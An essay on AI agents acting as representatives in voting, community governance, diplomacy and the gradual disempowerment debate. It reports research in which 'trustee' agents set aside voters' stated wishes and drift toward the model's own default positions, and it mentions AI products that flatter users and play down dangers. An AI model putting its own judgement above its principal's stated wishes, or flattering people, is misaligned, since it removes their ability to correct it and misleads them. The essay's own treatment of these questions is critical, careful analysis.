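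Suppose a ballot proposes limiting annual rent increases to 3 per cent. Of every 100 voters, 40 want that cap but would accept any cap over none. Another 20 want a 5 per cent cap, but would choose no cap over a lower one because they fear a lower cap would make landlords stop doing repairs. The remaining 40 want no cap or, failing that, the highest possible one. The 3 per cent cap loses 60–40, although a 5 per cent cap would have won by the same margin had it been on the ballot.

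The result doesn't show this, because the 20 moderates and the 40 opponents all voted no. An agent with only its owner's voting record couldn't tell the two groups apart either. It would have to ask her whether she would have accepted a higher cap, and how high. Once every agent has an answer, software can count the support for each possible figure, find that 5 per cent passes, and check that no other figure would beat it. The moderates and the opponents prefer 5 per cent to any lower cap, and the moderates and the 40 who wanted 3 per cent prefer it to any higher one, so it wins 60–40 in each case.

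Unlike the homeowners in Krier's bargaining club, voters and their agents also have no reason to lie if the rule is to adopt the middle answer. When everyone's preferred caps are ordered from the lowest to no cap at all, the middle answer is 5 per cent. It stays at 5 per cent even if the 40 who want 3 per cent claim to want 1 per cent.

A council could do the same by putting a few more figures on the ballot paper. Agents become useful when a policy has many adjustable parts, for example if the cap also needs rules for new buildings, small landlords and major repairs. Few people would rank hundreds of combinations. According to AI Frontiers, computer scientists are developing a general method called generative social choice, in which AI systems learn people's preferences and repeatedly draft proposals until they have some that a large majority would accept.

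### When majorities run in a circle

The rent cap has a stable answer because everyone sees the options as points on a single line from strict to lax. There may be no such line when the options are different kinds of policy. Suppose three voters are choosing between a rent cap, a subsidy for tenants and new council flats.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cap | Subsidy | Flats |
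| Ben | Subsidy | Flats | Cap |
| Cara | Flats | Cap | Subsidy |

Ann and Cara prefer the cap to the subsidy, so the cap beats the subsidy 2–1. Ann and Ben prefer the subsidy to the flats, so the subsidy beats the flats 2–1. But Ben and Cara prefer the flats to the cap, so the flats beat the cap 2–1. Whichever policy is in force, a majority wants to replace it with another. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it would occur even if each agent represented its principal perfectly.

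If the council compares two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last will win. The official who sets the order can therefore choose the result.

AI Frontiers suggests that better representation could lead to more stable policies that take less political struggle to maintain. That is plausible for the rent cap, but in the case of Ann, Ben and Cara, easier voting could make policy less stable. When voting is slow and expensive, the city might adopt one of the three policies and keep it for years. If agents can call a vote every night, the city could go through all three within days.

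The agents might find a compromise that ends the cycle, but new options can also extend it. Suppose the three voters have £90 to divide by majority vote. An equal split of £30 each loses to a plan that gives Ann and Ben £45 each and Cara nothing. Cara can then offer Ben £50 and keep £40, and they outvote Ann. Whatever division the voters choose, some majority can gain by overturning it.

A rule can stop this, for instance by keeping each decision in force for two years or requiring a larger majority to reverse it. People could also report how strongly they feel, but then they would have a reason to exaggerate again. A country would have to make these constitutional choices before it let agents vote continuously.

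### Voting as a better-informed person would

A citizen might change her vote after a week of reading, even if it exactly matches what she thinks today. Fulay and colleagues suggest in their shareholder paper that agents might eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and resources to study each proposal. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), the choices people would make if better informed and more rational.

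Hidalgo thinks most people, including many elected politicians, lack the knowledge to make many complex decisions. Citizens' assemblies address this by giving randomly chosen people time to hear from experts and each other, but they have room for a few hundred people at most. An agent might give everyone some of the same benefit. If Joan supports a strict cap because she believes it will help her sister find a flat, and the evidence shows that it won't, she would probably want her agent to take that into account.

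But an agent that does so is acting as a trustee rather than a delegate, because it sets aside Joan's stated wish for a 3 per cent cap in favour of its own judgement about what she would think after studying the question. Joan also loses much of her ability to correct it. If she complains that she would never have voted that way, the agent can reply that she would have if she had read more. Somebody also has to decide what the imaginary, better-informed Joan reads and whom she believes. Fulay and colleagues call their agents delegates, which fits the ones that copy an investor's present views but not the ones they hope for later.

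Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested a related kind of trustee. They had the language model GPT-4o write profiles of 100 fictional American voters. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted for each of them, both on contested questions, such as immigration, and on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off she would be after a yes and after a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of the next six five-year periods. It then voted for the option with the higher total. A discount factor α reduced the weight of later periods:

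U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The choice of α can decide a vote by itself. If a yes scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the others, while a no scores 55 throughout, then yes wins by 340 to 330 when α is 1. When α is 0.5, no wins by about 108 to 98. (Some versions of the test used a single short-term and a single long-term score instead.)

When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, its votes generally moved towards expert opinion. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. On contested questions, the votes moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when not asked to represent a voter. Agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Most of the change came from Republican and low-income profiles. On contested questions, votes cast on behalf of Republicans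 matched the default 19 per cent of the time under the delegate and 62 per cent under the trustee. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent.

The models may have moved towards the experts only because they drifted towards their own defaults. On the questions where experts agree, every model's default was already the expert position, so such a drift would produce both this result and the movement towards defaults on contested questions. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they endorsed the trustee's choices. These models are old, but greater capability may not solve the problem, since the larger model from each company moved further towards its default on contested questions than the smaller one did.

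The test also measured only voters' welfare, which is narrower than what decides an informed vote. A landlord who knew that a rent cap would cost her money might still vote for it because she thought it fair. A trustee that considered only her welfare would get her vote wrong.

An agent could avoid this problem by showing people its prediction instead of acting on it, a possibility Fulay and colleagues raise in the shareholder paper. Joan's agent could tell her that it expects her to settle on 5 per cent once she has read the council's report on repairs, and give her the relevant pages. If she agreed, the vote would be her own decision, but she would have to do some of the reading that the agent was supposed to spare her.

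### How much people would tell their agents

All these designs need citizens to tell their agents what they want. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to ask how much two people would reveal. In their model both people have an agent, and each chooses only how much to tell it. The agent starts from a default guess, μ, about what people generally want. If its owner wants θ, it argues on average for

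λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person loses the square of the distance between the decision and what she wanted, plus the cost of briefing her agent.

Suppose the default is a 6 per cent cap and two flatmates both want 3 per cent. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each flatmate tells her agent enough to move it two thirds of the way from 6 to 3, and the decision is 4 per cent. Both wanted a lower figure, but each saved effort by relying on the other to bring it down. If one wants 3 per cent and the other 9, each works harder to stop the other from winning. They move their agents eight ninths of the way to their preferred figures, and the decision is 6 per cent, the same average they would have reached in person. More generally, Chen and colleagues find that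 people who disagree reveal more to their agents than people who agree.

They also prove that using agents never brings the decision closer to what the two people, taken together, want than if both took part themselves. Agents can, however, save effort. For the flatmates who agree, using agents leaves each of them worse off by about 2.1, with 1 coming from a decision that is one point off and 1.1 from the briefing. Agents are worth having only if taking part in person would leave each of them worse off by more than that. One person can still get a decision she likes better, typically because her views are close to the default and the other person's agent argues too weakly for a view that is further away.

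Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. Nobody in the model reveals everything, because it assumes an infinite penalty for complete disclosure. The model also covers only two people settling one question, which is much simpler than an election. Applying the same formulas to larger groups gives worse results, because each agent has less effect on the average. If 18 tenants all want 3 per cent, none of them tells her agent anything, and the group ends up with the default of 6 per cent.

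Someone who skips a ballot because one vote hardly matters has the same reason not to brief an agent, which is a problem for the argument that proxies would help people who lack time. Chen and colleagues find that people reveal more when briefing is easier, for instance when they can do it by voice. Hidalgo's digital twins could make it even easier by learning from what their owners already read and buy, if the owners were willing to share that.

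## Agents that act for communities and states

Joan can brief her own agent and switch it off if it serves her badly. If the tenants in her building want to share an agent to deal with the landlord, they first have to settle who counts as a tenant. A lodger pays no rent to the landlord, but he will probably pay more if the rent goes up. A family moving out next month may prefer cash to a new boiler. Theorists call this the group identification problem, which Mongin (2018) treats as one of two representative applications of the theory of collective judgement. A vote on who belongs doesn't solve it, because somebody has to decide who may vote.

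The tenants must also decide who instructs the agent and who can dismiss it. If the chair writes its instructions and is the only one who reads its reports, the agent in effect works for the chair, even though the tenants pay for it. These decisions are easier for a group with clear rules. In *Collective Wisdom*, List suggests that a central bank's monetary policy committee may be organised well enough to count as something like an agent, whereas a random crowd of pedestrians is not. A neighbourhood often has so little formal organisation that it is closer to the crowd.

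Large groups also find it harder to supervise their agents. Joan's agent can tell her everything without telling the landlord, but an agent for 20,000 residents can't tell them all the lowest price the town would take without the buyer hearing it as well. A large group therefore has to trust a few people to see the agent's instructions, or wait until the deal is done to find out what the instructions were.

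### Three councillors and a school

Suppose a town's agent is negotiating the sale of an old school on instructions from three councillors. They have agreed to sell if the town no longer needs the building and the developer's offer is fair, and otherwise to keep it.

| Councillor | Building no longer needed? | Offer fair? | Sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | No | Yes | No |
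| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's answers are consistent, but an agent that follows the majority on every question has to tell the developer that the town doesn't need the school, that the offer is fair, and that the town won't sell. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Ann, Ben and Cara's majority preferences formed a cycle because they ranked rival policies differently, whereas the council's majority answers contradict each other because it decides connected questions one at a time.

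*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three conditions pass 2–1, yet every worker opposes the sacrifice.

Replacing majority voting, the most familiar method, with another way of counting votes would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no method can accept every combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything that follows from them.

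The contradiction can also build up over time. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, so by September it can no longer decide the rest of the budget on its merits. A council that meets monthly has some chance of noticing the conflict, but an agent that polls residents every evening on that day's issues could collect incompatible instructions much faster.

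### What each way out costs

The councillors could vote only on the two conditions and let the agent use the results to decide whether to sell. It would then sell the school, although two of the three oppose the sale. In the workers' case, the same rule imposes a sacrifice that nobody wants. The councillors also have to agree on which questions to vote on. They could just as logically vote on the need for the building and on the sale, then conclude that the offer must be unfair, although two of them think it fair.

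This rule also rewards lying. Dora objects only to the price. If she pretends to think the town still needs the building, that condition fails 2–1 and she gets the outcome she wants.

If the town votes only on the sale, it avoids these problems, and the agent refuses the offer. But the agent can't answer if the developer asks what would change the town's mind. A higher offer would win over Dora and the sale would pass, so an agent that knows only the final vote may miss a deal that a majority would accept.

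Another solution is to let one person, such as the mayor, decide whenever the answers conflict. List and Pettit observe that company directors often have this role, though shareholders can revolt. Members then no longer have an equal say. If the councillors overlook the problem, the software decides by default, because an agent with contradictory instructions has to do something, and its behaviour depends partly on its provider.

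The council could instead demand a larger majority. With three connected questions, List and Pettit's rule accepts an answer only if more than two thirds of members support it, which means at least 21 votes in a council of 30. A council of three would have to be unanimous, so the agent has no instructions. As List and Pettit say, most groups that worked this way would get nothing done.

Finally, the councillors could keep talking. If Emil comes to agree that the town doesn't need the school, he will support the sale and the contradiction disappears. More generally, an odd number of members will reach consistent majority decisions if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end. Discussion may bring members closer to such a line, but success isn't guaranteed, and talking takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

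For a single sale, the agent could report the contradiction and wait a week, but that is much less practical for the constant small deals Krier has in mind.

### Agents that a community controls

In *Civic AI*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford propose many small local agents that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off, instead of one powerful system for everybody. They call each one a Kami, a name that combines an acronym with the Japanese word for a spirit. Tang (2026) explained in a speech at Oxford that a kami belongs to a particular place, and the kami of a river does not manage the forest. A school might have one agent, and a clinic or a trade union another.

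A Kami runs on an ordinary laptop, and its memory and record of sources stay with the people it serves. They can replace its language model, so they don't depend on any one provider. They retire the Kami when they no longer need it. Tang also thinks a local system is easier for people to correct. Those who can't afford a laptop with 16 gigabytes of RAM would use an online model through a service that retains no data, so they would still depend on an outside company.

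This design gives a community a good deal of protection against the provider but much less against its own members. Whoever keeps the laptop can edit the Kami's memory or turn it off, so the town still needs a rule for choosing and replacing that person.

The trials so far don't test the problems of a group that has to elect, instruct and dismiss its agent, because only two people tend the Kami involved. Tang and a collaborator, Tenzin Yangtso, built it from their own writings and arguments and entered it in two discussions on Habermolt. In one, on whether AI systems should follow fixed values or a process, 85 per cent converged on democratic processes. Tang speaks of hundreds of agents taking part, which is hard to reconcile with the 159 that Low and colleagues counted on the whole site two months later.

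Tang's better-known and much larger example dates from 2024, when scam advertisements with deepfaked celebrities were flooding Taiwan's internet. Organisers texted 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lottery to mirror the population. The participants met online in 44 rooms, where AI transcribed the discussion and sorted the arguments. The core recommendations won 85 per cent support, and Tang reports that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94 per cent within a year. The fall may be due more to enforcement than to the way people deliberated. Because the participants spoke for themselves, the case supports using AI to assist a meeting but not to attend in people's place.

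In 2023, public assemblies in Taipei and Tainan wrote different constitutions for how AI models should behave. Tang wants each city to tune its own models, and wants the Hakka and Hoklo communities and Taiwan's 16 Indigenous nations, which have 42 language varieties between them, to do the same. Tang calls this "nested stewardship", but the proposal leaves open what happens when these communities overlap. An Indigenous woman who lives in Taipei belongs to both her nation and the city, and if their agents disagree about a housing project, both can claim to speak for her.

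Tuning a model for an Indigenous nation also takes recordings, stories and translations, and someone needs the authority to provide them. Individual consent is not enough, because if one family withdraws its recordings, the nation's agent will still speak for that family using what its neighbours supplied. But if elders or an elected council decide for everyone, the family may be unable to withdraw. Governing the data therefore raises the same questions as governing the agent, and the nation would have to answer them before tuning begins, because a story is difficult to remove from a model afterwards.

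### Speaking for those who cannot answer

Some groups can't instruct an agent. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes using AI to give a voice to future generations, animals and the natural environment, whose interests decision-makers tend to neglect. The paper separates the right to speak from the right to decide. An AI system with neither right might draw up an agenda that reserves time for the concerns of people not yet born. With only the right to speak, it could advise a city on how new housing would affect local ecosystems. With both rights, it could sit on a wildlife conservation board, argue for endangered species and vote on funding.

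Their example of a working AI voice is a modest one, "Future of Nature", a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF. It used AI to show how Britain's environment might look under different scenarios, with the AI acting as a narrator for nature. Visitors could discuss what they saw, but no decision depended on a vote.

Rivers, animals and future people cannot correct an agent that speaks for them. Suppose a river has an agent on a board that must decide whether to remove a weir. Removal would help the salmon but drain a pond full of rare newts. If one designer tells the agent to value migrating fish and another tells it to value rare species, the two versions will vote differently. Neither the salmon nor the newts can object. A person born in 2090 can't object either, and might want an untouched forest or the cheap electricity that a dam there would have provided.

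Scheuermann and Aristidou propose that biologists and other experts check what the AI says, and that experts and stakeholders decide whether it gets a vote. The checks would catch factual mistakes, but the choice between salmon and newts is not a factual question, and the agent's mandate comes from whoever wrote its instructions. Still, without the agent, usually nobody on the board would mention the newts. As an adviser, the agent can do some good even if it is partly wrong, because the other members can dispute its arguments, but if it has a vote, its mistakes count even after everyone has recognized them.

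Some people could answer questions themselves but are hard to reach. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, describes a United Nations University project called "Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla", which is testing avatars that represent refugees and combatants in the Sudan–Chad border region. A language model answers questions using documents that another AI agent, the "anthropologist", compiled. Albrecht thinks such avatars could help assess needs quickly in places too dangerous for surveys, train negotiators, and test policies before anyone approaches the communities. He reports promising results but gives no measure of how closely Amina's answers match those of actual refugees.

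Amina is a simulation, like the landlord's model of Joan, because no refugee authorised her. Albrecht wants communities to be informed and able to opt out, and says that proxies should add to direct participation, not replace it, since taking part is itself a right. But refugees can't opt out of a proxy they haven't heard of. Asking people directly may also be more practical than it seems. Vaswani reports in *AI can't broker peace* that the UN used a platform called Remesh during Libya's peace process in late 2020 to collect the views of thousands of citizens, in local dialects and over basic mobile phones.

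### Large and small delegations

States already have people to speak for them, but some have far more than others. At COP27, the UN climate conference held in Egypt in 2022, the United Arab Emirates registered 1,073 delegates and Brazil 574, while small island states averaged 36 (McSweeney, 2022, *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP27?*). More than 100 countries had 50 or fewer. The gap remained three years later. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) lists 3,805 people for Brazil, the host, 789 for China and one for Nicaragua.

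These figures are provisional and are a poor measure of negotiating strength. Some countries give part of their quota to campaign groups, and the Emirates were about to host the next conference. The Democratic Republic of Congo registered 459 people for COP27 and the United Kingdom 93, but this does not mean that Congo was five times as strong.

Small delegations have too much to read. A climate negotiation can involve more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents. A commentary for Project Syndicate argues that AI "co-pilots" could give Bhutan, which sent 15 delegates to COP27, the same analytical power as countries with large teams of experts. A delegate could use one during the talks to check what a draft clause would mean for her country's laws and interests. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, suggests that five people with the right AI could match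 the analysis and drafting of a mission of 50.

The best-known trial took place in Bonn in July 2025 with climate negotiators from nine African countries. An AI system from the start-up ComplexChaos interviewed them, generated questions and combined their answers to help them find common ground before the formal talks. The company's founders report in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* that 91 per cent of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed and that coordination took 60 per cent less time. Both figures come from feedback after the sessions. The founders don't give the number of participants or describe a comparison group, and they have an interest in the result.

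Even if the figures are right, they show only that countries on the same side agreed among themselves more quickly. That is valuable, because nine small delegations with one position are harder to ignore. But the nine countries didn't negotiate against a large delegation in Bonn, so the exercise can't show that they would have won better terms. Larger delegations can also use the same software. And reading is only part of a delegate's work. If 12 talks run at once, Nicaragua's one delegate can attend only one, however good his briefing is.

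### Helping diplomats and replacing them

Nearly all official uses of AI in diplomacy are to assist people. The US State Department uses it to translate and summarise documents. In November 2026 the UN's climate secretariat opened an improved version of its assistant, AskUNFCCC, to everyone at COP31 in Antalya. According to the Turkish report *COP31'de katılımcılar için yapay zeka destekli AskUNFCCC asistanı kullanıma sunuldu*, it finds documents and meeting times. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used open-source software to build himself an assistant that remembers his speeches and papers, and he says he doesn't dare switch it off. But he told an audience that "you can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability".

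Some uses come closer to bargaining. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built a simulator from 374 peace agreements to support Western diplomats in talks on Ukraine. According to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, the user enters her priorities and gets a draft agreement, with an estimate of how acceptable each provision would be to the main parties. Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of Vladimir Putin, described a more partisan method in November 2026. According to 72news.ru (2026), he said one can ask AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position better. He did not claim to have done this in actual talks.

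In all these cases a person still decides what to propose and whether to sign. But a delegate with 15 minutes to respond to a 40-page draft may simply read out what the co-pilot suggests, in which case the co-pilot has largely determined her response.

Agents that negotiate on their own for states exist mainly in experiments. *TradeWar* (2026) tests language-model agents in stylised trade negotiations and states that it is not meant to guide real policy. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents exchange one short, non-binding message before each move. In one version, each agent is told that it represents a nation and should maximise that nation's prosperity and influence, measured in points. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses similar games to test theories of international relations, but does not claim that the models behave as states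 do.

Collecting points is about the simplest mandate an agent can have. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that real states want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home at the same time, and that their ministries disagree about the balance. A state has no single principal whose wishes an agent could learn. If the trade ministry thinks a deal is profitable but unsafe, and the defence ministry thinks it is safe but unprofitable, the agent faces the same problem as it did with Dora and Emil. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, for work on evaluating AI in foreign policy and found 12 relevant papers. Governments may have done more in secret, but there is little public evidence on whether these systems are fit to negotiate.

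### Negotiating with a foreign model

Suppose an island state is selling fishing rights to a large country. Its government would accept as little as £30 million a year, and its delegation prepares with a model from a company based in that country. If the delegates type in their minimum, the figure passes through the company's computers. The company may never look at it, but the delegates have to trust that it won't.

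Delegations also have to trust the advice. At COP31, one app offered to analyse countries' submissions and group those that were aligned. The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026) warns that unknown designers could use such a tool to nudge countries into alliances or opposing groups. Bias can also be unintentional. UNIAN reports that when researchers put several models through simulated crises, Llama chose force in 45 per cent of cases, while others gave way too readily. Those models are now old, but a delegation that depends on one product takes on any bias it has.

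Pozniak and Sania add that governments have limited ability to examine the systems they deploy, and that shared data and infrastructure make it hard to switch suppliers later. If allied ministries all use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. A shared model also helps the other side, because the large country's negotiators can enter the islanders' likely questions and see what concessions it recommends.

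One response is to run an open model on the delegation's own computers, much as a Kami does. That keeps the £30 million private and prevents a supplier from cutting off access or changing the model during the talks. It doesn't remove leanings the model acquired when it was trained elsewhere. Pozniak and Sania suggest that developers let governments test models in secure settings, using invented scenarios that reveal no secrets, and that governments hire people who can run the tests. The smallest delegations are the least likely to have such people.

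This weakens the case for AI as an equaliser. Raja Mohan's five diplomats match 50 only if they have what he calls a sovereign AI stack, meaning systems their own country controls. The Project Syndicate commentary instead recommends that poorer countries use leading developers' tools rather than wait to build their own, because the United States and China hold most of the money and expertise. Both positions are reasonable, and together they suggest that small states can have analytical help soon or independence later. The nine African countries in Bonn chose early help, using a system that ran on OpenAI's models. The Antalya AI Pledge, launched at COP31, mentions access to computing, data and training for the least developed countries and small island states, but it is voluntary and creates no obligations, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026).

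### Loyal to the government

Suppose the islanders' agent is private, unbiased and very good, and gets £45 million for the fishing rights instead of £30 million. Local fishers lose £40 million a year in catches. If the government compensates them from the fee, everyone can be better off. If it spends the money on a presidential palace, the fishers lose as much as they would have with a worse agent. The agent is faithful to its principal in both cases. The problem began before the agent made the deal, because the government was willing to accept £30 million for something that would cost its own people £40 million.

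The tenants had a similar problem with their chair, but they can vote out a chair or move. Pozniak and Sania observe that citizens harmed by a foreign policy failure may be unable to hold anyone to account, leave for another country or repair the damage, and that many of the people affected are foreigners who had no say in the policy. Better negotiating software does not solve these problems, and it could make them worse if it lets a government manage with fewer diplomats and officials, some of whom might have objected to the deal or told a newspaper about it.

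Citizens can't ask to see the agent's instructions either, because the large country would then learn about the £30 million. They can instead have a vote on the finished agreement, through a parliament that must ratify it. That check works only if parliament has time to study the agreement. If agents conclude agreements in hours, a government will be tempted to see ratification as a delay and ask for powers to skip it. The fishers' best chance of getting their £40 million is to demand it before parliament votes.

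## Representatives as protection for ordinary people's influence

The fishers have some leverage over their government even between elections. They pay taxes and feed the capital, and their cousins serve in the police. If the government ruins them, it loses revenue, and the police may refuse to clear a blockaded harbour. Some researchers fear that AI will take this leverage away from almost everyone. At least one of them thinks giving each person an AI representative would solve most of the problem.

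### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two ways in which people keep institutions in line. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and unintentionally because institutions depend on them. A state needs workers it can tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers who will follow orders, so it has to keep most people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Firms need staff and customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may protect people even more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

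AI could end governments' dependence on ordinary people. If machines do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and automated security forces won't refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because each firm that replaces its accountants has a good reason to do so, and firms that hold back lose out to competitors. In the milder version, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but decide less and less. In the severe version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

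Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies that earn their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. They compare this to the resource curse, in which governments that get their revenue from oil have little reason to build schools, because educated citizens add little to that revenue. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and people still have to manage it.

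The record of oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, counts Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

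Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. If so, automated police may be a greater danger than the new source of revenue, because a ruler with nothing to fear from his people has one less reason to fund public services such as hospitals.

### Greenblatt's case for representatives

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thinks that representatives would mostly solve this problem if they helped people use the power they still have. For this to work, he thinks everyone must have a representative that is aligned with them and competitive, meaning roughly as capable as the agents that other actors use. The representatives must also arrive before people have lost their influence. Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and presents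 it as a quick guess.

Greenblatt doesn't expect representatives to keep people employed. Drago and Laine want to begin with tools that make workers more productive, so that firms need those workers for longer, and to align AI with individual users later. Greenblatt objects that businesses already have huge incentives to build such tools, and that faster growth might also speed up the development of AI that replaces the workers. He thinks Joan's agent should protect what she already has, such as her savings, legal rights and vote.

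The argument about savings relies on what AI researchers call strategy stealing. If the richest investors find a good way to grow their money, a small investor with an equally good adviser can do the same with her smaller sum, so her share of total wealth need not shrink.

Joan's agent would also watch for a loss of control. Suppose her pension fund owns shares in a company whose board now approves whatever its AI system proposes. The shareholders still vote every year, but their votes no longer change anything. Few pension savers would discover this. An agent could read the company's filings and warn Joan while the shareholders could still replace the board. Greenblatt wants agents to give similar warnings when voters are losing control of a democracy.

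Finally, the agent would point out Joan's own mistakes. If she were about to sell her shares in a public AI fund to clear a credit card debt, it could show her what the shares might be worth in 20 years and ask whether she would regret the sale. She could tell it to stop giving such advice.

This protection depends on people wanting to hear bad news. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a future in which most people choose AI products that flatter them and play down the danger. Developers stop selling franker products because their answers make the developers look bad, and the few people who still get honest warnings can't persuade anyone else. The notes treat this future as coherent but not very likely, partly because companies' own staff would have strong reasons to want honest advice.

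Greenblatt is unsure whether good representatives could be ready in time. He would like AI companies to release new models more often, so that the public's agents don't fall far behind the ones companies use internally. He would also require companies to let outsiders adapt their models to individual users.

### Keeping a share of the wealth

Investment is the easiest part of Greenblatt's case to check with numbers. Suppose ordinary households own 10 per cent of a country's wealth, and the owners of the other 90 per cent earn 6 per cent a year and reinvest all of it. If the households leave their money in accounts that pay 3 per cent, their share after 30 years is

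0.10 × 1.03³⁰ / (0.10 × 1.03³⁰ + 0.90 × 1.06³⁰) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 per cent. The households have more than twice as much money as when they started, so they may not notice that their share has fallen by more than half. Agents that earned them 6 per cent would have kept it at 10.

But households' share of total wealth depends on how fast their wealth grows after they have paid their bills. Households without wages have to live on their investments. If their agents earn 6 per cent and they spend half of it, their wealth grows by 3 per cent and their share again falls to 4.5 per cent. Their share shrinks as much as it would have with a job and bad advice, even though their agents have done everything Greenblatt asks of them as investors.

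| Yearly growth of the households' wealth | Their share after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 0 per cent | 1.9 per cent |

Growth of 5 per cent might be realistic even for households that spend nothing. A commenter on a post by Kulveit cites the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* for the point that large fortunes grow more easily, because many profitable strategies need a lot of money to start. Equally good advisers would not remove that advantage.

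The last row shows a policy that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend no more than the returns. Nobody would run out of money under this rule, but people who spent all their returns would live on a fixed income in an economy that had grown more than fivefold, and they would own a steadily smaller part of it.

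People who own almost nothing gain little from good investment advice. If Joan has £5,000 in savings, a 6 per cent return earns her £300 a year, about a week's rent.

The notes accept that power would become very concentrated but dispute Kulveit and colleagues' claim that humans as a whole would lose out. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Humans could tax any wages that AI systems did earn.

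Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than this assumes. Buying a fair share of an economy is hard during a technological upheaval, because much of the future wealth will belong to companies that don't exist yet. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution very rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on investments rely on the government to respect their claims after it no longer needs their work. Another commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. That obstacle seems the easiest to remove, since a government could change the rules or a company could sell shares to the public.

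### Firms and states will have agents too

Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that AI representatives would help only at the margin, even if each one were perfectly aligned with its principal. He does agree that people should have them, and the paper he wrote with Douglas and others lists "AI delegates" among its remedies.

Kulveit's first reason is that individuals are not the only actors. In his example, people hold 60 per cent of the power to get things done, and companies and states hold 20 per cent each. If only individuals got AI agents, their share would grow. Kulveit finds it strange to expect that only individuals will get them, because AI companies and governments will surely have agents too. Those agents will probably be better, since spending more on computing buys a more capable agent.

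A large company can already hire better lawyers than Joan can, but Kulveit thinks AI makes her position worse. For now, the company's cleverest lawyer is still only human, so Joan or her own lawyer might outwit him. Once both sides rely on AI models to do their thinking, Joan will be using a cheap model against the company's expensive one.

Companies also make decisions rather badly at present, because information gets lost as a decision passes through several departments. Software could fix much of this. Joan's brain already runs her own affairs well, so she has less to gain. Kulveit writes that it is probably "easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

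Kulveit imagines that people hold 60 per cent of influence and that companies and states hold the rest. If AI doubles what people can do and quadruples what companies and states can do, people's share falls to 43 per cent, although everyone has become more capable. If the multipliers were reversed, their share would rise to 75 per cent. Nobody knows the real multipliers, and Kulveit admits that his conclusion is uncertain.

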